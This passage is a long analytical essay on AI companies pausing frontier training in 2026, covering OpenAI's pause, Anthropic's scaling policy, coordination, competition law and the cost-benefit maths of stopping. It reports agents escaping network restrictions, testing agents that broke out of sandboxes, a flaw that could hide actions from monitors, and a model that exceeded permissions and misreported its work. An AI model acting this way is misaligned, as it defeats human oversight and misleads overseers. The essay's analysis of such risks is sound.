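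If the 30-minute rule covered this model, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach. The alert came sooner than the rule requires, but the stop came much later than it allows. The model did little harm during the delay, which would have mattered more if the model had been attacking another company.

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, because it had found a gap in its network controls that could also affect other runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do further red-teaming. These were more specific than the condition for the largest run in August because they named a particular fault and a particular activity.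 However, OpenAI did not say what result the red-teaming had to produce.

OpenAI never restarted the run that caused the pause. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), it decided not to train that model any further, even though the reward signal, the score that guides reinforcement learning, had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was a cautious choice, since the penalty should have made the model less likely to repeat the behaviour. But the penalty could not show what else the model had learned by then.

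To find out whether the rest could restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out, working on isolated copies of its infrastructure with code and configuration details to help them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported those in outside software to the maintainers. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

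The company reported only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. A difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, might still have existed. The restart therefore depended partly on whether staff could stop a model quickly after an alert.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room to do this. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it cuts off further output from models in research within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own working off switch. Staff still have to decide to use it, and in September most of the delay came after a person had started to review the alert.

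OpenAI also published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September, while the pause was in force. They recommend an alert system that pages someone on call and can pause the affected run automatically. They also recommend storing the agents' records where nobody can alter them, which would help investigators after an incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. September's events support this, since the safety case contained a false assumption that nobody had noticed.

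Since its 11-day pause, OpenAI has run frontier training and most evaluations without live internet access, giving its agents a stored collection of web pages to search instead. The restriction has no end date. OpenAI intends to keep it until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified which safeguards, according to Diario TI.

OpenAI disclosed this pause much faster than the first one. It published a technical report on 25 September, five days after the incident and while training was still on hold. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. Kahn also questioned whether the report covered everything. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

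On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes, so part of the public evidence behind the restart came only from OpenAI.

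OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The claim is plausible, because the company had stopped nearly all advanced work on its best models while its competitors continued theirs. But OpenAI was arguing for common safety standards at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise the loss.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was almost ready for sale. It had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the internet eight days earlier.

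Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. The model did worse than earlier versions on important safety measures, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

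These faults concern how a model tends to behave, not the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures. A model could have them without being any better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so a developer that stopped only at capability thresholds would have had no reason to withhold GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.1 was also less prone than earlier models to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain explained in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure that it stayed within its limits. OpenAI had met the same problem in July with its long-running model. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent that works alone for hours, so this conflict is likely to return with later models.

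Neither Mint nor Asianet Newsable gives test scores or a pass mark for GPT-6.1, so it is hard to judge from outside how far the model fell short. OpenAI's earlier release of GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, suggests that the standard is not absolute. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. The same model had behaved perfectly in OpenAI's own test with planted targets. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another, so a decision to release can depend heavily on the choice of test.

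The decision put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, since Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out. But OpenAI kept most of the value of what it had spent on pretraining, because it retained GPT-6.1's underlying model for further reinforcement learning, which would lead to later members of the GPT-6 family. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In its account of its safety process that month, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards.

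### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused some of its own work in the same weeks as OpenAI but did not announce this until 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company disclosed three incidents in July, then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It also briefly paused its own tests of those models and, for several weeks, the higher-risk parts of their reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) reported that in one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

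Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by the time of the announcement. Its pause targeted the riskier training environments, so it was narrower than OpenAI's, which stopped all reinforcement learning on the company's newest models intended for release. A narrow pause interrupts less training, but it works only if the company can tell in advance which environments are risky. OpenAI's September incident happened during an ordinary search task, which does not sound high-risk.

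The timing of Anthropic's disclosure is awkward. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had probably not yet restarted all the training it had paused after the July incidents. Its claim and its pause do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can pause some training environments without slowing its overall progress. But customers and regulators who compared the two companies in August would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused anything.

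### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that no incident had prompted. He said Anthropic had done this to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

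Delaying pretraining is one of the simplest ways to stop, because there is no half-finished model to preserve, no user loses a service, and the company can use its chips for something else. It also comes earlier than OpenAI's pauses, which interrupted reinforcement learning on models that already had advanced skills.

Anthropic used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count reflects effort, but it is a poor measure of risk without a breakdown by severity, since a few serious flaws could matter more than thousands of small ones. The restart condition is also loose, because Anthropic has set a date for the review but has not published a measure of satisfactory progress. In January it could defend either starting or waiting.

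Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic has a new advanced model, the company will not use it to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of a better one. Some evidence supports the concern. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

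A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when each model generation takes less time to build. If a company needs 180 days per generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. If AI help cut this to 28 days, the same wait could lengthen the cycle by up to 50%. These are upper limits because staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule therefore slows development only slightly today but would slow it more if progress accelerated sharply, which is the situation Amodei worries about.

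A fourteen-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, saw the gap as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei had already said that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

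Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. A single day's trading is poor evidence, since many other things move a newly listed share, but it does not suggest that a company should expect investors to punish it for announcing a delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince the company of this.

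Within these limits, he considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice. He argues that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, Anthropic gave up a large part of any lead it had over its closest rivals.

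## Whether a rival's conduct should count in the decision

When one developer stops, its competitors usually carry on. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without any promise that OpenAI or a Chinese company would wait too. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a company should consider its competitors' conduct when deciding whether to stop. Anthropic has given both answers in successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

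### The old promise and its exception

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If those safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, traces an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy broadened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent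 protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

So a single careless competitor could already release Anthropic from its promise. Many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with Version 3.0, which no longer implied a pause. One of its three reasons was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models existed by the time it ended. The ambiguous results gave Anthropic a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

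Political interest had also moved from safety to competitiveness. One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. RAND, a US research institute, had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It recommends that every developer go much further and make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the company's own chief executive could use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic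 wrote that it could not commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic justified the split with a collective-action argument. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, so the pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

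The argument for continuing because rivals would works only if they would in fact continue, if they are more dangerous than the company that pauses, and if that company cannot do useful safety work after falling behind. Every developer can persuade itself that its rivals are more dangerous, but they cannot all be right. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each laboratory may think itself more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going.

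There is some evidence against the third point. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, an individual's blog, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Yet in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company winning the AI race. Anthropic had delayed a release but not stopped training, so its recovery is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, though it suggests that a leading company can recover from a delay of several months.

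### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic has retained some promises to delay but made them depend on what its competitors do. These promises appear in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The strongest apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
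|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes its significant lead is gone |
| Competitors with highly capable models are careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
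| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and a cost to Anthropic no higher than the competitor's | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This leaves out the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it would not have to delay. Neither promise to delay applies without clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

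*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which it designed to match its definition of "highly capable". One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this.

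Outside reviewers had come close to the same finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, the reviewers calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

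If highly capable models are imminent, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what it knows about its competitors. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be hard to show. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic can still pause for any other reason, as it clarified in April in Version 3.1. The November delay is an example. But a company that is free to pause has not promised to, so nobody can hold it to account if it carries on.

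### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accused it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not assure safety. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. These show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for the sake of caution, but Calvin's complaint was that its policy no longer required this.

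Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about Version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have admitted that it would not pause alone, which they think was the best choice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

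They also welcome the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced with the new version, because these cover some models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to continue. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also point out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised minimum spending on safety or a board vote before risky releases without giving up much.

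Critics somewhat overstate what Anthropic gave up, because its old rule already let it relax its strong safeguards if competitors lagged. The new rule is still weaker. For the most demanding safeguards, Anthropic now promises less by default, and more only if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic had perfect information about competitors. But information is normally poor in a secretive industry, and the old rule would then have kept the safeguards strong, while the new one does not require them.

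Other companies may loosen their rules too. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on its policy. They worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding transparency in return. If several companies each promise to be careful only when everyone else is, they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing.

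### Three ways to stop together

A company that will stop only if its rivals do needs a way to coordinate with them. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Unlike a fixed moratorium, the scheme takes effect only when a test finds a problem, so it depends on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities.

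The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would not depend on a test result. If a generation takes 180 days, the wait would lengthen it by at most a third to a half. If AI help cut a generation to 28 days, the wait could lengthen it to between 88 and 118 days, allowing three or four generations a year instead of 13.

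The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause now, followed by an international deal. This avoids waiting for a test to fail or for governments to finish negotiating, but the first countries or companies would have to stop before they know whether the rest will.

| Proposal | What must be true about China | What must be true about competition law | What must be verifiable |
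|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing after failed tests | Chinese developers join, or are too far behind to matter | Authorities tolerate an agreement between competitors, or legislators require one | Whether each company tests honestly, reports failures and stops |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The US can keep its lead despite the wait | Little, because a law imposes the wait | Which model each company's researchers use, and for what |
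| A pause now, then a deal | The US lead lasts until there is a deal | A government orders the pause, or each company stops independently | At first, that the companies have stopped; later, that both countries comply |

### Competition law

American competition law is a serious obstacle to any pause that companies arrange among themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

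Safety may not be a defence. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the Act's basic policy. Companies that lost such a case could owe triple damages, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but companies have little assurance that others will follow. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement between companies, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that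 an agreement existed.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead does not expect such a law soon. A smaller remedy would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a public inquiry into cooperation between competitors.

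Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination would need government support. Anthropic was slow to turn this into a legislative proposal. After the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, the company's head of federal affairs said the pacing ideas were too new to include. He said the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment in support (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

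The suspicion behind competition law also applies to this debate. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the leading company's guidance. A pause that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader most, so a government would have good reason to set the terms itself.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

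Amodei proposes addressing the verification problem with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. These evaluators could see whether researchers were using a new model too early, which no outsider could tell from the company's products.

Anthropic promised in September to give evaluators full access, and OpenAI later did the same. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither has done so, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's review of Anthropic shows how this limits what the public learns. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text, and Zinner notes that the removed material included forecasts for future models, on which its November finding was partly based.

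A waiting period is also hard to define. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator could check those decisions only with detailed access to individual projects, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more capable.

Evaluators inside an American company cannot check a Chinese company. According to Felstead, Anthropic wants any joint pause to involve several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions and verifying that the others have stopped. The US and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of inspecting each other's training runs.

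### Would a slower America lose to China?

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies. To prevent this, he supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown is less dangerous than many people think, because Chinese companies gain so much from following American ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. However, the leading US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute, which the think tank IFP estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, training a model on another model's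 answers.

If this is right, holding American models back for six months would also leave Chinese developers without about six months of new models to copy, so the gap might barely change. Limits on compute would reduce the lead more, but only gradually. If a 16-fold compute advantage, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of it.

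These estimates rest on little evidence, and the argument depends on copying that American companies are trying to stop. Anthropic says its latest measures have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. The better such measures work, the further behind Chinese companies should be, but the less they would slow down when American companies do. Copying is hardest to prevent in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because a model's actions on a customer's computer remain visible.

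None of this reassures a company that stops alone, because its closest competitors are American. ChinaTalk argues for a slowdown across the US, perhaps without any agreement with China. Amodei opposes a general pause for reasons that go beyond China, including his belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, better verification alone could not settle the disagreement.

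### How much harm would happen anyway

The main unknown is what share of the harm would still happen if one developer stopped. This share, called displacement, affects any estimate of what a stop would achieve, and it depends on the kind of harm.

Displacement could be high when the danger comes from users, because a criminal who loses access to one model may switch to an equally useful one, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Testers can check this by giving the same dangerous tasks to competing models, including open-weight ones, on the day of the stop. If the competing models fail where the withdrawn model succeeds, the stop prevents some harm until they catch up.

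The chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway should be much lower for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had paused before its agents attacked Hugging Face, there is no reason to think that a competitor's agents would have carried out the same attack. Competitors may have accidents of their own, but most of those would happen whether or not OpenAI paused. A rival's recklessness is therefore a weak reason to continue a training run that is dangerous in itself. It would be a stronger reason if the pause sent staff, customers or money to the rival and sped up its work.

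Displacement also depends on whether competitors copy a cautious decision or take advantage of it. They have copied less demanding ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But when an open letter in 2023 called on every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, none did. The pauses of 2026 don't show whether companies copy each other's pauses, because each company stopped after its own incidents or on its own schedule.

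A better test would compare competitors' training schedules, compute purchases and release plans before and after one company announced a pause. Anthropic's six-week delay could be a test case, but outsiders never saw its original schedule or those of its competitors. Embedded evaluators at several companies could record these plans in advance. For Chinese developers, the test would be whether their progress slowed in the months after American companies released fewer models.

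## Calculating the costs and benefits of stopping

The displaced share is one of four quantities that decide whether a stop is worth its cost. Stopping pays when

p × H × (1 − d) > C

where p is the chance of a harm that stopping would prevent, H is the size of that harm in money, d is the displaced share (the part that would happen anyway), and C is the cost of stopping. The left side is the harm that a stop avoids on average. If a harm of $1 billion has a 2% chance of happening, and half of it would happen anyway, stopping avoids $10 million on average and is worth up to that much.

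People usually know less about p than about the other three quantities, so it helps to solve for it:

break-even probability = C ÷ (H × (1 − d))

Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of harm, p, is above this figure, so decision-makers can judge whether p is above or below it without estimating it precisely.

### A two-week pause

Suppose a developer sees worrying behaviour in a training run on 100,000 accelerators, which it rents for $2 an hour each, and considers pausing for two weeks. The idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in total. The developer also expects to lose $300 million because its next model would reach customers later, so C, the cost of pausing, is about $367 million. If the harm would cost $50 billion and pausing would prevent all of it, the break-even probability is $367 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.73%.

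| Case (illustrative) | Cost of stopping | Harm that counts | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $367 million | $50 billion | 0.73% |
| Half the harm would happen anyway | $367 million | $25 billion | 1.5% |
| The developer counts only the tenth of the harm that it would pay for | $367 million | $5 billion | 7.3% |
| Both of these | $367 million | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| Chips cost $3 an hour | $401 million | $50 billion | 0.80% |
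| The lost lead is worth $3 billion | $3.07 billion | $50 billion | 6.1% |

The lost lead makes up more than four-fifths of the cost of stopping, so the price of chips matters little, but the lost lead is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Inc. Russia, or about $1.8 billion every two weeks. If a model that would raise revenue by 17% arrived two weeks late, a company of that size would lose about $300 million in revenue. The real loss could be smaller, since revenue is not profit, or much larger if customers moved to a rival permanently.

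A break-even probability of 0.73% also means that a barely worthwhile pause prevents a disaster about once in 136 times. Even a company that paused only when justified would look overcautious the other 135 times, and outsiders could not easily tell its good judgement from nervousness.

### Pausing to run a test

The example assumes that the pause prevents the harm. Leaving chips idle for two weeks prevents very little harm if the developer then resumes with the same model and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic used most of their 2026 pauses to look for faults and fix them, so the value of those pauses depended on what the companies found. Economists call the gain from making a better-informed decision the value of information.

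Suppose the developer spends the two weeks on a test that finds 80% of dangerous defects, and can repair any defect it finds. The test also raises a false alarm in 10% of sound models, and each false alarm costs a second pause. The pause breaks even when

0.8 × p × H = C + 0.1 × (1 − p) × C

With the same C and H, that happens when p is about 1%. An imperfect test therefore raises the break-even probability only slightly, because the chance of catching a $50 billion problem outweighs the risk of missing a defect or pausing needlessly.

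Among 10,000 models, each with a 1% chance of a defect, about 100 have the defect, and the test catches 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound models. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or 7.5%, are real, but that is still far above the break-even probability, so a second pause after an alarm is worthwhile. Of the 8,930 models that pass, 20 have the defect, or 0.22%, which is low enough to justify restarting them.

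A model that passes the test may still need another. If 5% of models had the defect, 1.2% of those that passed would still have it. That is just above the break-even probability, so pausing again for a second test would be justified. The second test would have to be different, since the same one would probably miss the same defects. The test's detection rate matters more here than its false alarm rate. If it found only 20% of defects, for example because models underperformed on purpose, the break-even probability would rise to 4%.

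Even a perfect test has no value if its result cannot change the decision, as when managers intend to restart on a fixed date whatever the testers find. A test is worth most when the managers are undecided and the alternatives are expensive. Suppose the developer could not repair a defect and would have to scrap a model worth $10 billion. Without a test, scrapping it would make sense only if the chance of a $50 billion harm were above 20%. At exactly 20%, scrapping and continuing both cost $10 billion on average. With the test, the pause would cost $367 million, scrapping models after an alarm would cost an average of $2.4 billion, and defects that the test missed would cost an average of $2 billion. The total is about $4.8 billion, so the test saves more than $5 billion.

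### Money already spent

If a company has spent $180 million on a $200 million training run, the $180 million is a sunk cost and should be left out of the calculation, even though stopping may feel like a waste of that money. The company can still count the low cost of finishing the run, because the remaining $20 million is a future cost.

Many people find it hard to separate money already spent from money still to be spent. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether an airline company should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar could not detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. Forty-one of 48 people said yes when the company had already spent $9 million on the project, compared with 10 of 60 when it had spent nothing.

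In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial chief. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw called this escalating commitment, and the usual explanation is that people invest more to justify their first choice.

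Later studies have mostly supported Staw. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people. But when Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled decades of research in 2012, they found that responsibility for the original decision tends to increase commitment. Staw and two colleagues also followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. An AI developer could apply this by having someone other than the person who launched a run decide whether to continue it.

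Setting the criterion beforehand also helps. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways of reducing escalation, and one that worked was to set a minimum result in advance and change course if the project fell short of it. A developer can choose a stopping rule more impartially before a training run starts, because nobody has yet spent anything on it or defended it in meetings.

The rule helps only if the company keeps it when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he now expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher when a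 decision is pending. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, a week before the cut-off date of its next assessment of that risk. It said the threshold had been hard to apply, and in November it declared that it had met the revised version.

Anthropic ignored sunk costs in one case. While it was training the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug in one dataset taught the model to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. Anthropic found that fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but it still restarted training from before that dataset. The compute it had used since then could not be recovered either way, so the relevant cost was repeating the work. Anthropic judged this to be less than the risk of keeping a model with hidden damage.

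Long contracts for chips can also tempt a company to continue. Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on compute over the next decade, about 80% of it under agreements that it could not cancel or that required payment even if it didn't use the chips, Inc. Russia reported from the company's prospectus. Money owed either way is no reason to continue a dangerous run. The compute cost of a pause is the chips' opportunity cost, which falls if they can do other useful work. If the developer in the example moved its chips to work worth $1.50 per chip-hour, the two weeks would cost it $17 million in compute instead of $67 million.

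### When the probability is a guess

Rare disasters have few past cases to count, so p is a judgement. Analysts often split the event into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. Anthropic did this for new kinds of biological weapon in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident.

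Multiplying the low figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500, which is 400 times higher. For ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes.

Someone who thinks the two extremes equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 100, which is ten times higher than a middle figure such as 1 in 1,000. Because the formula requires an average, the result depends mostly on the pessimistic estimate unless there is good evidence against it.

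The steps may also depend on each other. Mowshowitz argues that groups would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that success depends on how much AI helps. If AI doubled the chance of each of the three steps, the overall risk would rise eightfold. Mowshowitz thinks even the top estimate of 0.2% a year is too low for the risk without AI help. This is his own judgement, and he gives no competing calculation, but his point about dependence does not rely on that judgement.

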